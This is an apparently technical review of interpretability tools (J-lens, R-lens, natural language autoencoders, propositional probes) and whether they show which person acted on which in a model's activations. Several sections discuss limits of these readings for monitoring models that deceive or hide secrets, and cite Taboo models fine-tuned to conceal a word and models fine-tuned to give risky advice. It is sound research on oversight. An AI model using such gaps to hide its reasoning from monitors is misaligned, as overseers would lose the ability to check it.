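Suppose the activation for "The doctor treated the nurse" is (3, 2, 2). The direction for "doctor" is (1, 0, 0), the direction for "nurse" is (0, 1, 0), and the third number is 2 if the doctor acts and −2 if the nurse does. Matching pursuit picks "doctor" at strength 3, then "nurse" at strength 2, and stops with (0, 0, 2) left over. For "The nurse treated the doctor", it picks the same words at the same strengths and leaves (0, 0, −2). The J-space component is (3, 2, 0) for both sentences, and the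 information about who treated whom is entirely in the remainder.

The remainder makes up most of a real activation. Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-space component never explained more than 10 percent of the variance in activations. Dawlah and colleagues give a figure of 6 to 7 percent for activations, but that is the median for vectors that represent single concepts. Gurnee and colleagues made these vectors by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 to "Tell me about" a concept, recording the activation just before the answer, and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts.

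### A small component with large effects

Gurnee and colleagues tested what this small component does by swapping one word for another inside a running model. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens lists "spider", although neither the prompt nor the answer contains that word. When the researchers exchanged the activation's components along "spider" and "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, swaps produced the expected new answer 70 percent of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent on Haiku 4.5.

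Another test compared the J-space component of a concept's vector with the rest of the vector. The researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. At every token position, they swapped in either the J-space component of a different item's vector or the rest of that vector, scaling both changes to the same size. The new item was among the model's five most likely answers 59 percent of the time with the J-space component, but only 5 percent of the time with the rest, which held about 93 percent of the variance.

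However, models do a lot without the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage with a question about it, and swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the question's tokens. The model reported that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The sparse autoencoder features outside the J-space were mostly low-level ones for syntax and bookkeeping. Tracking which noun is the subject of a verb is a similar syntactic task, so the J-space is not an obvious place to look for who did what to whom.

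Gurnee and colleagues themselves raise the problem of binding, which is that a reading containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three concepts are related. They consider it plausible that the model organises these concepts into relations that the J-lens cannot detect, but they leave the question open.

The lens may also miss part of what the model has ready for use. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* stresses that the J-space is supposed to approximate the model's working memory, not be identical to it. There is also some doubt about how well the lens works on small models. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the logit lens, an older and simpler method, beat it at every layer of GPT-2 small and at all but one layer of GPT-2 medium. Both models are much smaller than those in which Dawlah and colleagues looked for roles.

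### What the R-lens changes

Dawlah and colleagues also used the R-lens, which Blank, Bhatia and Nanda developed in *R-lens: Making J-lens more faithful on early layers* (2026) to get clearer readings near the start of a model. The J-lens calculation works backwards from the final layer, and errors may build up on the way. The R-lens simplifies this calculation by treating the divisor in each normalisation step and the nonlinear factor in each activation function as constants. Where the network multiplies two branches together, the R-lens splits the credit evenly between them.

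The changes help most in early layers. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens lists "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens doesn't until layer 14. The advantage grew with model size, and the smallest models showed none. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a public collection of fitted lenses, describes its J-lenses and R-lenses as matched pairs that differ only in their gradients. These were each fitted on 25 prompts, compared with the thousand that Gurnee and colleagues used.

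Blank, Bhatia and Nanda's R-lens has one direction per vocabulary token, and they did not test it on binding. Dawlah and colleagues write in one passage that the R-lens indexes its directions by relation instead, but Blank, Bhatia and Nanda describe no such change. Agreement between the two lenses suggests that a result doesn't come from errors in the backward calculation, but it is not evidence of how a lens designed for relations would perform.

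### A test with the same people in opposite roles

*A Bag of Concepts?* tested Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT, a version of the largest Gemma 3 model trained to follow instructions. Its sentences come in families of four, in which one person is either the agent or the patient and comes either first or last. After each sentence, the researchers add the question "Who treated someone?" and compare the probabilities of the two people as the answer. One family works like this:

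| Doctor's role | Doctor's position | Sentence | Log-odds of "doctor" over "lawyer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | First | The doctor treated the lawyer. | +8.75 |
| Agent | Second | The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | +8.37 |
| Patient | First | The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | −1.00 |
| Patient | Second | The lawyer treated the doctor. | −2.38 |

The log-odds are the logarithm of one probability divided by the other, so a positive number means the model gives "doctor" the higher probability. The sign matches the role in all four sentences. Position changes only the size, and averaging over the two positions removes most of this effect. Without this design, a probe could score well by learning that the first person mentioned is usually the agent.

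The main set used three pairs of people: doctor and nurse, teacher and student, and driver and passenger. Each pair appeared in four constructions: active and passive sentences, clefts such as "It was the doctor who…", relative clauses, and sentences about giving something to someone. Each combination had 50 families, so every model processed 600 families, or 2,400 sentences.

### Roles in the activation but hardly in the J-space

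Dawlah and colleagues trained linear probes to decode the role from the activation at the end of the sentence, at a layer about three-quarters of the way through each model. They compared the whole activation with its J-space component, which used at most 16 words, and with the remainder. Since 16 directions hold much less information than a full activation, they also tested a random 16-dimensional subspace. Guessing would give 0.50.

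| Decoded from | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 0.989 | 0.975 | 0.978 |
| Remainder outside the J-space | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.974 |
| Random subspace | 0.643 | 0.589 | 0.590 |
| J-space component | 0.587 | 0.573 | 0.574 |

Removing the J-space component hardly affected the probe's performance. With only that component, the probe still performed a little above chance, so some trace of the role may be present there. The strongest words in the readings included grammatical terms such as "Passive", "noun" and "pronoun", but knowing that a sentence is passive doesn't help much in telling who did what unless you also know which person is its subject.

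The J-space scored below the random subspace on all three models, but the gap was clear only on Qwen. On both Gemma models the gap was 0.016, and in a related test on Gemma-3-12B the random subspace's score varied by 0.017 between random draws. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the random directions were the same for every sentence, while matching pursuit chose new words for each one. The safer conclusion is that the J-space did no better than random directions, not that it did worse.

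The result also held for the multiplying probe, which could read roles stored as tensor products. At the person's own token, it scored only 0.522 on Qwen's J-space component and 0.449 on Gemma-3-12B's. Varying the probe's training penalty raised the J-space score to 0.645 at best, and the random subspace still did better. The researchers also repeated the probe at several other layers in two of the models and got similar J-space scores.

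The near-perfect scores for the whole activation came from probes tested on sentences about the same pairs of people they were trained on. A probe could therefore score well by learning how "the doctor acts on the nurse" differs from its reverse, without finding anything that doctors, teachers and drivers have in common as agents. When Dawlah and colleagues trained the probes on two pairs and tested them on the third, accuracy at the end of the sentence fell to 0.283 for the whole activation and 0.320 for the J-space.

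Scores that far below 0.5 mean the probes were systematically wrong. Reversing every answer from the probe on the whole activation would have made about 72 percent of them right. Dawlah and colleagues attribute the reversal to the probing setup because it affected every part of the activation, so they made the scores within pairs their main result. But this leaves no evidence of a general "agent" direction at the end of the sentence, in the J-space or anywhere else.

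At the person's own token, probes on the whole activation did transfer to new pairs, scoring between 0.594 and 0.644, while probes on the J-space stayed at chance, between 0.510 and 0.524. The modest whole-activation scores are partly unavoidable. "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The doctor was treated by the lawyer" both start with "The doctor", so the activation at "doctor" is identical in both and can't contain the doctor's role. Even a perfect probe would therefore reach only 0.75 on active and passive sentences.

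On Qwen, 16 random directions scored 0.713 at this token, well above the 0.594 for the whole activation that contains them. A probe with thousands of inputs, trained on only three pairs, probably learns details of those pairs that don't apply to others. These figures are therefore weak evidence about how much role information the activation holds, though the J-space scored lowest on all three models.

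Every probe also read the sentence before the model reached the question. This could matter because Gurnee and colleagues found that a question can bring information into the J-space. While their model processed a passage, numbers for its line lengths appeared in the readings only if an earlier instruction had made the count relevant. Dawlah and colleagues did not test whether asking "Who treated whom?" *before* the sentence would bring roles into the J-space.

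### Why the steering result is weak

A probe can decode information that the model doesn't use, so Dawlah and colleagues also tried to change the roles. They fitted a role direction in two ways. The first, difference of means, subtracts the average activation for a person as patient from the average for the same person as agent. At the end of the sentence, the resulting direction varied too much when they refitted it on resampled data. The main results use the second method, which finds the direction that most raises one person's score as the answer to the question relative to the other person's.

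Pushing along such a direction might only make "doctor" a more likely answer overall, without changing the doctor's role. To distinguish the two effects, the researchers measured the gap in average log-odds between sentences where the doctor acts and sentences where the doctor is acted on. In the doctor and lawyer family, these averages are 8.56 and −1.69, a gap of 10.25. A push that raises both averages by 1 makes "doctor" more likely but leaves the gap unchanged. If a push makes the model treat the doctor as the agent in every sentence, the lower average rises towards the higher one and the gap shrinks. A push in the opposite direction should shrink the gap by lowering the higher average. The binding score is the average reduction in the gap across the two pushes.

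The pushes changed the answers. On Gemma-3-12B, a push towards agent moved the log-odds by +0.94 and a push towards patient by −0.99, while a random push moved them by only −0.01. But the pushes did not change the binding score as expected, and on all three models their effect on it was indistinguishable from that of the controls. On Gemma-3-27B-IT, the strongest push gave a score of −0.18, meaning the gap widened slightly, and a push along the direction for a person who wasn't in the sentence, such as a chef, gave −0.22.

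Dawlah and colleagues conclude that the J-space contains directions that steer what a model reports about roles but does not contain the representation the model uses to assign them. The experiment doesn't support this very well. They derived the direction from the answer scores, so we would expect it to change the answers. They also fitted it to the whole activation, and nothing in their procedure confines it to the J-space.

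The edits may also have been too weak. To check, the researchers swapped the J-lens components of the two people, such as "doctor" and "nurse", which should have made the model more likely to name the other person. They required the probability to change by at least 0.05, but the largest change on any model was 0.0048. They acknowledge that this failure limits the steering result, which could mean either that the direction is irrelevant to binding or that the edit didn't reach it.

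A likely reason is that they edited one token at one layer. Gurnee and colleagues edited every token position in most of their swaps, often across a band of layers. Qin and colleagues exchanged roles in Gemma-3-27B by editing the tokens of both people throughout the layers, although their texts were about family relationships, not agents and patients. A model that stores a role at several layers and tokens could easily recover from a change to one token at one layer.

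### Damage to binding in one model, possibly two

The last experiment removed J-space content and measured whether the model got worse at roles. At one layer, Dawlah and colleagues set the activation's projection onto its ten strongest word directions to zero. They asked about the role as before, and also asked which of the two people matched a professional cue. This recall question needs the people but not their roles, so it shows whether the damage is specific to binding. For each question, the researchers calculated the fraction of the model's original log-odds margin that the edit destroyed. The binding deficit is the fraction for roles minus the fraction for recall. At the person's token, the results were:

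| Model | Role accuracy before | Role accuracy after | Binding deficit | Deficit with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.790 | 0.768 | +0.014 | −0.009 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.883 | 0.736 | +0.273 | +0.101 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 0.990 | 0.740 | +0.275 | +0.006 |

After the edit, Gemma-3-27B-IT clearly got worse at roles in particular. Its recall accuracy was still 0.920, and removing ten random directions, which changed the activation by a similar amount, did almost nothing. The result held with another J-lens (a deficit of 0.299) and with the R-lens (0.280). But the same edit had no effect at the end of the sentence.

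Dawlah and colleagues count the two other models as showing no damage specific to binding. This is reasonable for Qwen, where the edit was about five times as large as the random one and still made little difference. Gemma-3-12B's result is unclear rather than negative. Its deficit was almost the same as the larger Gemma model's, but it failed the condition that the role and recall questions be about equally hard, and random directions also did some damage. The larger Gemma model is the only one of the three trained to follow instructions, so the experiment can't show whether size or training explains the difference.

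The model may need the J-space component to assign roles even if it doesn't store them there, which could explain why the edit does damage although the probes found almost no role information in the J-space. In half of the active and passive sentences, "doctor" comes before the verb, so the edit there happens before there is a role to delete. It can still remove part of what identifies the doctor, which the model needs at later tokens to connect the doctor to the treating. The recall question should detect such damage, but its professional cue may make the right answer easier to guess.

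### What survives the limits

The comparison within pairs is the strongest result. On three models from two families, a simple probe identified who acted with at least 97.5 percent accuracy from the whole activation, but with less than 59 percent from the J-space component. The result doesn't depend on the failed editing check. It covers English sentences about three pairs of people, read before any question about them. It doesn't show that models have one general representation of the agent.

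It also doesn't show that the J-space plays no part in binding. Gemma-3-27B-IT needed something in the J-space to answer questions about roles, and the steering experiment was too weak to settle this for any of the models. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that the J-space affects only what a model reports about roles and not how it assigns them.

The decoding result alone is a problem for anyone monitoring a model. The probe had the full J-space component, including the exact strength of every word, and still got the role wrong about two times in five. A person who reads only a ranked list of words has less information. If the list includes "deceive", "user" and "model", the monitor has a good reason to investigate, but the list is not enough to conclude that the model is the one deceiving. Dawlah and colleagues did not test whether free text does better, and they suggest testing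 this by comparing the lenses with an NLA on Gemma-3-27B-IT.

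## Whether full sentences preserve relations better than lists of concepts

A word list containing "doctor", "nurse" and "treat" doesn't specify who treated whom. A verbalizer that describes the same activation in a sentence can hardly avoid specifying this, because an English verb needs a subject. The sentence helps readers only if it gets the roles right. If it reverses them, readers can't tell from the sentence alone, whereas readers of the list can see that the roles are missing.

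An NLA's training doesn't directly check the choice of roles. The verbalizer gets more reward for choosing the right roles only if they help the reconstructor, and a simple model shows how strong that incentive is.

### The reward for getting a role right

Let $s$ be +1 when the doctor acts and −1 when the nurse does, with both equally common. Suppose the role shifts the activation by $s\,a$, where $a$ is a fixed vector, and the rest of the activation varies independently of $s$. The role then accounts for a share $p$ of the total variance, equal to the squared length of $a$ divided by that variance.

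The description makes a claim $t$ about the role, also +1 or −1, which is right with probability $q$. The reconstructor sees only the claim. Its best estimate of $s$ is the average value of $s$ when the text claims $t$:

$$q\,t+(1-q)(-t)=(2q-1)\,t$$

With this estimate, the average squared error in $s$ falls from 1 to $1-(2q-1)^2$. Since the role holds a share $p$ of the variance, the FVE rises by

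$$\Delta\text{FVE}=p\,(2q-1)^2$$

If the role makes up half a percent of the variance ($p=0.005$, an invented figure), a verbalizer that gets the role right 60 percent of the time adds 0.0002 to the FVE, and one that is always right adds 0.005. Perfect accuracy would therefore only raise an FVE of 0.700 to 0.705, even though an overseer might care more about who deceived whom than about anything else in the description.

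The formula also gives the full 0.005 at $q=0$, when every claim is reversed and the reconstructor has learned to undo the reversal. It assumes balanced roles. If doctors do the treating in 90 percent of sentences, a verbalizer that always writes "the doctor treated the nurse" is right 90 percent of the time, but the claim gives the reconstructor no information because it never changes.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* conjectures more generally, without proof, that in an optimal NLA, how much information a description carries about which account is true is limited by how much the relevant content contributes to the reconstruction error. If that content had no effect on the error, the description would carry no such information.

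### Why a small reward may still be enough

The gain in FVE understates the training signal available to the verbalizer. Reinforcement learning with GRPO compares several descriptions of the same activation, so content that all of them get right cancels out. The verbalizer learns to get roles right from how much better a description with the correct roles scores than an otherwise identical one with the roles reversed.

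In the simple model, the right claim leaves an error of $4p(1-q)^2$ in the role part and the wrong one leaves $4pq^2$, both as shares of the total variance. The right claim's lead is the difference, $4p(2q-1)$. With $p=0.005$ again:

| Probability that the text is right | Gain in FVE | Lead of a right claim over a reversed one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.0002 | 0.004 |
| 0.8 | 0.0018 | 0.012 |
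| 1.0 | 0.0050 | 0.020 |

At 60 percent accuracy, the lead is 20 times the gain in FVE, but it still has to be detectable despite other differences between descriptions. If the descriptions' scores typically vary by 0.03, also an invented figure, a lead of 0.004 reaches twice its standard error with about 450 descriptions of each kind. The baseline run in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* had 500 iterations with a batch size of 256, or at least 128,000 descriptions. If one in a hundred described a clear agent and patient, there would be just about enough.

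But this assumes that a single skill covers all roles. At the end of the sentence, Dawlah and colleagues' probes failed to transfer from some pairs of people to others, so $a$ may point in different directions for doctors and nurses than for teachers and students. Training would then have to teach many separate skills, each with less data.

The first row of the table shows another difficulty. If the verbalizer only guesses at roles, the reconstructor learns to ignore its claims about them, and a correct claim then adds nothing to the reward. Much therefore depends on the warm start. Claude can see the passage when it writes its summaries, so it probably gets most of the roles it mentions right, and a reconstructor trained on those summaries should begin by using claims about roles. Reinforcement learning then trains the reconstructor on the verbalizer's own text. If that text is often wrong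 about roles, the reconstructor will rely on those claims less, and the incentive to get them right will shrink.

Some useful information fades during training. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* tracked a set of test scores across 12 runs, and all the scores rose sharply in the first 100 iterations. After that, the reconstruction reward kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing when a book was written and at naming a plausible technique for a maths problem that the model had to answer immediately. The researchers suggest that information that helps reconstruction more replaces information that helps it little. They did not test roles, but a role with a small $p$ would face the same risk.

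When space is limited, a sentence can still show who did what to whom, because getting the roles right takes no extra words. For example, "The doctor treated the nurse" is the same length as "The nurse treated the doctor".

### What word analogies test

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* tested whether arithmetic on activations produces matching changes in the descriptions. The researchers used a well-known set of word analogies, such as "Athens is to Greece as Baghdad is to Iraq". They recorded an activation for each word separately, computed Greece + Baghdad − Athens, gave the result to the verbalizer, and counted how often the description contained "Iraq".

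They built 30,176 such combinations from 573 word pairs and tested them on the four open models for which Anthropic had released NLAs. When the activations came from the words' own tokens, 80 to 87 percent of descriptions named the target. The subtracted word almost never appeared, even though it is closely related to one of the added words.

"Baghdad" might suggest "Iraq" without any arithmetic, so a further analysis included only analogies where descriptions of the third word alone never mentioned the target. Descriptions of the combined vector still named the target 77 to 82 percent of the time. But the result depends heavily on the token, and hardly any descriptions named the target at the word that names the assistant's role in the chat format.

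This is good evidence that the verbalizer responds to directions in the activation and to their signs. It says little about who did what to whom. Suppose the first number in an activation is 1 for a capital and 0 for a country, and the second is 1 for Greece and 2 for Iraq. Then

$$\underbrace{(0,1)}_{\text{Greece}}+\underbrace{(1,2)}_{\text{Baghdad}}-\underbrace{(1,1)}_{\text{Athens}}=\underbrace{(0,2)}_{\text{Iraq}}$$

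The arithmetic produces Iraq, so the verbalizer only has to output the name. A list containing "Iraq" would pass without stating that Baghdad is the country's capital. An accurate description of either doctor sentence would mention both people, so no single word can show which sentence the activation came from. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only isolated words.

A single activation may not contain the relations between words. In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) compared vectors for kinds of water, such as icy and boiling, with vectors for temperatures in a small Gemma model. They measured the change from one kind of water to another and the change between the corresponding temperatures. The two sets of changes formed similar patterns, with a rank correlation of 0.62 against an average of 0.31 for shuffled labels. But corresponding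 changes were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.07. The link between boiling water and 100 °C thus lay mostly in the arrangement of many vectors, which a verbalizer reading one vector does not have access to.

### Differences between a model and its fine-tuned copy

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* also uses subtraction to find out what fine-tuning changed in a model. This requires an NLA trained on the original model to work on the fine-tuned one too. The paper tests 20 "Taboo" versions of each model, which Torrielli fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it.

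For Qwen2.5-7B, the FVE was 0.08 to 0.12 higher on these versions than on the original. It changed little for the Gemma models. For Llama-3.3-70B, it fell by 0.06 to 0.10 on neutral prompts and by 0.24 to 0.39 on prompts that asked for the secret, though it had started higher. The NLA stopped being usable on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had undergone much heavier training on code.

The researchers then gave both models the same neutral prompt, subtracted the original's activation from the fine-tuned model's, and had the verbalizer describe the difference. For most Taboo versions, at least one description named the secret word. The best tokens came before the user's message, so an auditor could find the word without getting the model to write anything. The result for "book" is less certain because the Qwen NLA also mentioned it for 40 percent of the differences from versions with other secrets. Verbalizers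 can also reveal the secret word without subtraction. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied unchanged verbalizers directly to 12 Taboo models and found the word in the descriptions at 14 to 27 percent of token positions.

An auditor would want to know that the model is *hiding* the word "moon", which is a relation. The descriptions tended to split this relation across tokens. Except in Gemma-3-12B, the tokens whose descriptions named the secret word were mostly not the ones whose descriptions mentioned secrets, hints or guessing. The researchers suggest that because descriptions are short, one dominant concept may crowd out the other. A reader can infer the relation by combining separate descriptions, but the descriptions themselves contain only the concepts.

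Something similar happened with three models that Turner and colleagues had fine-tuned to misbehave, for example by giving risky financial advice. An AI agent used different tools to work out what the fine-tuning had done. Its answers, graded from 1 to 5, averaged 2.67 with the NLA, 3.55 with the best method, and 1.80 when it could only question the models. The NLA's descriptions usually opened with the text's genre and format, such as "blog-style article tone", and mentioned the subject of the advice only in passing. The agent mistook these recurring labels for the main finding.

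Rewarding the verbalizer for stating a particular fact can help. In a further experiment, the researchers continued training with a reward for any description that contained the right word. Qwen's descriptions then named the secret word in 35.8 percent of cases on held-out Taboo versions, up from 9.2 percent, but Gemma-3-12B improved only from 5.9 to 10 percent. Qwen's descriptions also used words about concealment less often. Because this reward only encourages including a word, a reward meant to improve relations would have to depend on the whole claim.

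### Probes that output relations

Another option is to build the relation into the output format. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025) decode statements such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse) from a model's activations.

For the text "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", the method first uses probes to find the tokens that stand for names and occupations. It then compares those tokens within a *binding subspace*, a small set of directions along which tokens that belong together have similar coordinates. Suppose "Greg" and "nurse" both have the coordinates (1, 0) there, while "Laura" and "physicist" have (0, 1). Multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products gives 1 for Greg and nurse but 0 for Greg and physicist, so the method pairs Greg with nurse.

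The probes were trained on simple English templates but also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. Feng and colleagues tested them in three situations where models' answers misstated the input because of prompt injections (instructions hidden in the input), backdoors or gender bias. In all three, the decoded statements still agreed with the text. Dai and colleagues later compared this approach with their own grid of entities and relations, using texts about people such as a nurse and a chief executive, and report that the grid recovered the bindings more reliably.

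These results show that a reading of activations can preserve some relations, but the method requires a fixed list of things to look for. An earlier version of the paper (2024) describes the test setting as a closed world with finitely many predicates and properties. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that ordinary probes can't produce a proposition nobody anticipated. It considers the binding approach a partial answer, because that approach can combine names and countries it has found separately. But a set of probes for jobs and countries would never reveal that a model was planning to deceive someone, whereas an NLA could.

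The published examples are also easier than the doctor sentences. Greg can work as a nurse but not the reverse, so the order is obvious once the method has paired the two words. Doctors and nurses, however, can treat each other. A similarity score is the same in both directions, so it could show that the two belong to one event but not who acted. The method would also need a probe for the agent role, and Dawlah and colleagues found no general one at the end of the sentence.

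This kind of binding poses a different problem for a verbalizer, because the binding subspace works by comparing two tokens and an NLA reads only one. The coordinates (1, 0) at "nurse" don't show what "nurse" is bound to without the matching coordinates at "Greg". The doctor sentences are more promising for a verbalizer, because a probe could decode the role from the single activation at the end of the sentence.

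### A role-swap test for NLAs

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether NLA descriptions get roles right, such as the comparison Dawlah and colleagues suggested. The closest evidence comes from the altered descriptions in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. But the false claims there mostly replaced one term with another, and shuffling the words destroyed phrases and quotations as well as roles.

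Most of the materials for a proper test already exist. Gemma-3-27B-IT answers the role question almost perfectly, Anthropic has released an NLA for its layer 41, and experimenters could reuse the balanced sentences from Dawlah and colleagues. The main probes from Dawlah and colleagues read a later layer, so experimenters would first have to fit new ones at layer 41 and confirm that the role is decodable at the full stop. If it isn't, a verbalizer's failure to report the role wouldn't be evidence against the verbalizer.

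The verbalizer would then describe the activation at the full stop of every sentence. A grader who sees only the description would record whether it makes the doctor the agent, makes the nurse the agent, or leaves the roles unstated. Guessing would be right half the time and, because the design is balanced, so would always naming the first person mentioned. With 2,400 sentences, the standard error on an accuracy near 50 percent would be about one percentage point if every description stated a role. Three pairs of people are still too few to generalise from. The grader should count direct quotations separately, since copying "The nurse was treated by the doctor" preserves the roles without interpreting them. The same grader could read the J-lens word lists for the same activations.

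To test the reconstructor, the experimenters would exchange the two people in a description and reconstruct both versions. Let $z$ be the original description and $z'$ the exchanged one. Of the two sentences that differ only in who acts on whom, let $h$ be the activation for the one whose roles match the wording of $z$, even if the verbalizer was describing the other, and let $h'$ be the activation for the other sentence. The measure is

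$$\cos\left(AR(z)-AR(z'),\;h-h'\right)$$

A clearly positive value means the reconstructor preserves the roles stated in the text, whether or not the text is correct, and a clearly negative value means it reverses them. As a control, the experimenters would rewrite the description from active to passive, which changes the word order but not the roles. If that moves the reconstruction just as far along $h-h'$, the reconstructor is probably following word order.

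The two measurements together would narrow down the cause of a failure:

| Roles in the text | Reconstructor follows the exchange | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly right | Yes | The text carries the relation and the reward supports it |
| Mostly right | No | The accuracy comes from the warm start, and longer training could wear it away |
| Near chance | Yes | The reconstructor could use the roles, but the verbalizer hasn't learned to supply them |
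| Near chance | No | Neither half uses the relation |
| Mostly reversed | Yes, but backwards | The pair has developed a private convention |

A last step would test whether the model uses what the text describes, by adding $AR(z)-AR(z')$ to $h'$ and asking the model who treated someone. Inserting the actual activation from the role-reversed sentence, a control Dawlah and colleagues propose for their own steering, would also work here. If even that doesn't change the answer, the model is getting the role from other tokens, and a failure to steer it with the text would not be evidence against the description.

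If the descriptions are near chance, subtracting the activations could help explain why. The difference $h-h'$ cancels the medical setting and most of what else the two sentences share, so the role makes up a large part of what remains, compared with perhaps half a percent of the full activation. If a verbalizer described the role correctly from this difference but not from the full activation, it would be able to express the role but would be omitting it in favour of content that training rewards more. If it failed on both, it might be unable to read roles at all. But it might also fail on the difference because it has never trained on differences, so the experimenters would need to check that it can describe other differences between sentences.

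## What the unreconstructed part of an activation contains

An FVE of 0.7 leaves 30 percent of the variance unexplained. The earlier calculation used a made-up figure of half a percent for the role, so the unexplained variance could hold sixty pieces of information of that size. Some loss is unavoidable because a short text can carry only so much information, and a standard result from information theory gives a rough limit.

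### How much a short description can carry

Take a single number that follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with variance $\sigma^2$. If a sender has $R$ bits to describe it, the smallest possible average squared error is $\sigma^2\,2^{-2R}$, so each extra bit cuts the squared error to a quarter. Now suppose an activation consists of $d$ independent numbers like this, all with the same variance. The best plan is to give each number an equal share of the bits, $R/d$, and the limit becomes

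$$\text{FVE}\le 1-2^{-2R/d}$$

The number of bits in a description depends on how predictable its words are. If 300 tokens carry 3 bits each, which is an assumption, the description carries 900 bits. Spread over 5,120 numbers, that is less than a fifth of a bit per number, and the limit is

$$1-2^{-1800/5120}\approx 0.22$$

Doubling the estimate to 6 bits per token raises the limit only to 0.39, but ceselder's NLA for Qwen3.6-27B, whose activations each have 5,120 numbers, reached about 0.78.

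The activations therefore can't be 5,120 independent Gaussian numbers with equal variance. That is the hardest case to compress for a given total variance, and any regularity raises the highest FVE that a given number of bits can reach. The most likely regularity is that far fewer directions hold most of the variance. If about 1,000 directions held all of it equally, 900 bits would be enough for an FVE of 0.7.

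When the variances differ, an ideal code no longer divides its bits equally. It sets one level of acceptable error and spends bits only on components whose variance exceeds that level. Suppose an activation has four independent components with variances of 16, 4, 1 and 0.25, and the description has 3 bits. The best level is then 1:

| Variance of component | Bits spent | Error left | Share of component kept |
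|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 1 | 94% |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 75% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0% |

The total error is 3.25 out of a variance of 21.25, so the FVE is 0.85. With four equal components, 3 bits would give an FVE of at most 0.65. Uneven variances make a high score possible, but the description loses all information about the two smallest components. The score would be the same even if the model's later computation depended only on those two components.

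An ideal code drops a component only if its variance is below the error left in each direction. With 1,000 or so equal directions and an FVE of 0.7, that error is about 0.03 percent of the total variance. A role that accounted for half a percent of the total variance, along one direction, would be well above this threshold. Naming it would take one bit and add 0.005 to the FVE, while a bit used elsewhere would add about 0.0004. If an NLA omits roles of that size, lack of space is probably not the reason. The weak training signal described earlier is a better explanation, since how closely a verbalizer approaches an ideal code depends on its training.

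Shorter descriptions can recover less of an activation. Chalnev's system in *Cycle consistent activation oracles* has only 128 tokens to describe each activation, and its reconstructions reach a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the originals, or an angle of about 37 degrees. Chalnev accepts that a lot of information is lost and recommends training a probe instead when the question is known in advance.

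### What the score rewards

In *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, an informal post about an NLA for Qwen3.6-27B, the FVE depended more on a description's specific details than on its topics and styles. The experimenter rewrote 400 descriptions in two ways. Replacing the names, numbers and quotations with others of the same kind lowered the FVE by 0.219 on average, while replacing the topics and styles but keeping the specifics lowered it by 0.072. In one description, changing "Bing Maps" and "Redmond" to a payment company and Austin lowered the FVE by 0.89, while changing the subject from geography to accounting lowered it by 0.003.

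These figures probably overstate how much the specifics contribute, because a wrong name can make the reconstruction less accurate than leaving the name out would. The two kinds of rewriting may also have changed different numbers of words. Still, the gap was even wider on Anthropic's public NLAs, at 0.394 against 0.103. A reader who follows the advice to read for themes is relying on the part of the text that affects the score less.

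The same experimenter split the reconstruction into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Reinforcement learning raised the FVE from 0.185 to 0.413, and about 95 percent of the gain was outside. Gains spread evenly over the whole activation would have given nearly the same figure, because the J-space holds only 6 to 7 percent of the variance. More usefully, the experiment showed that the part inside hardly improved, because it was already close to its final level after the warm start.

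Most of what this NLA failed to reconstruct must also lie outside the J-space, because the J-space could account for at most 7 of the 59 percentage points of variance left unexplained. Outside the J-space, Dawlah and colleagues could decode roles almost perfectly, and Gurnee and colleagues found features for syntax and bookkeeping. The missing portion is large enough to include the roles, but nobody has shown that it does.

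A description with a low score can still capture what matters. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) trained a small NLA for Qwen3-1.7B that reached an FVE of 0.63 on web and chat text but only 0.30 on the model's own reasoning about maths problems. Its descriptions of that reasoning still helped predict what the model would do. Just before a paragraph that began with "Wait", 43.6 percent of the descriptions contained that word, compared with 1.7 percent before an ordinary paragraph.

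Vitenko then edited descriptions at 35 points in one piece of reasoning to predict the next step of the solution instead of a doubt. As in the reward experiment, the average difference between reconstructions from the original and edited descriptions gave a steering direction. Adding it at paragraph breaks shortened the model's output on grade-school maths problems by 45.8 percent, while accuracy fell by only 0.82 percentage points. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points.

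The steering was very strong, since each added vector was as long as the activation. Vitenko also didn't test whether hand-written text with no connection to the activation would have worked as well. Still, the experiment shows that a reconstructor with an FVE of 0.30 can produce a direction that changes how the model reasons.

Sparse autoencoders show a similar mismatch between the size of what they miss and its effect. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) compares two measures of what an autoencoder misses. The first is the share of variance it fails to explain. The second is the share of influence in an attribution graph that passes through "error nodes", which stand for everything the autoencoder left out. One share cannot be used as an estimate of the other. Researchers have also tested whether a regression can predict the missed part from the original activation. Where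 it can, the missed part has a regular structure and is not just noise.

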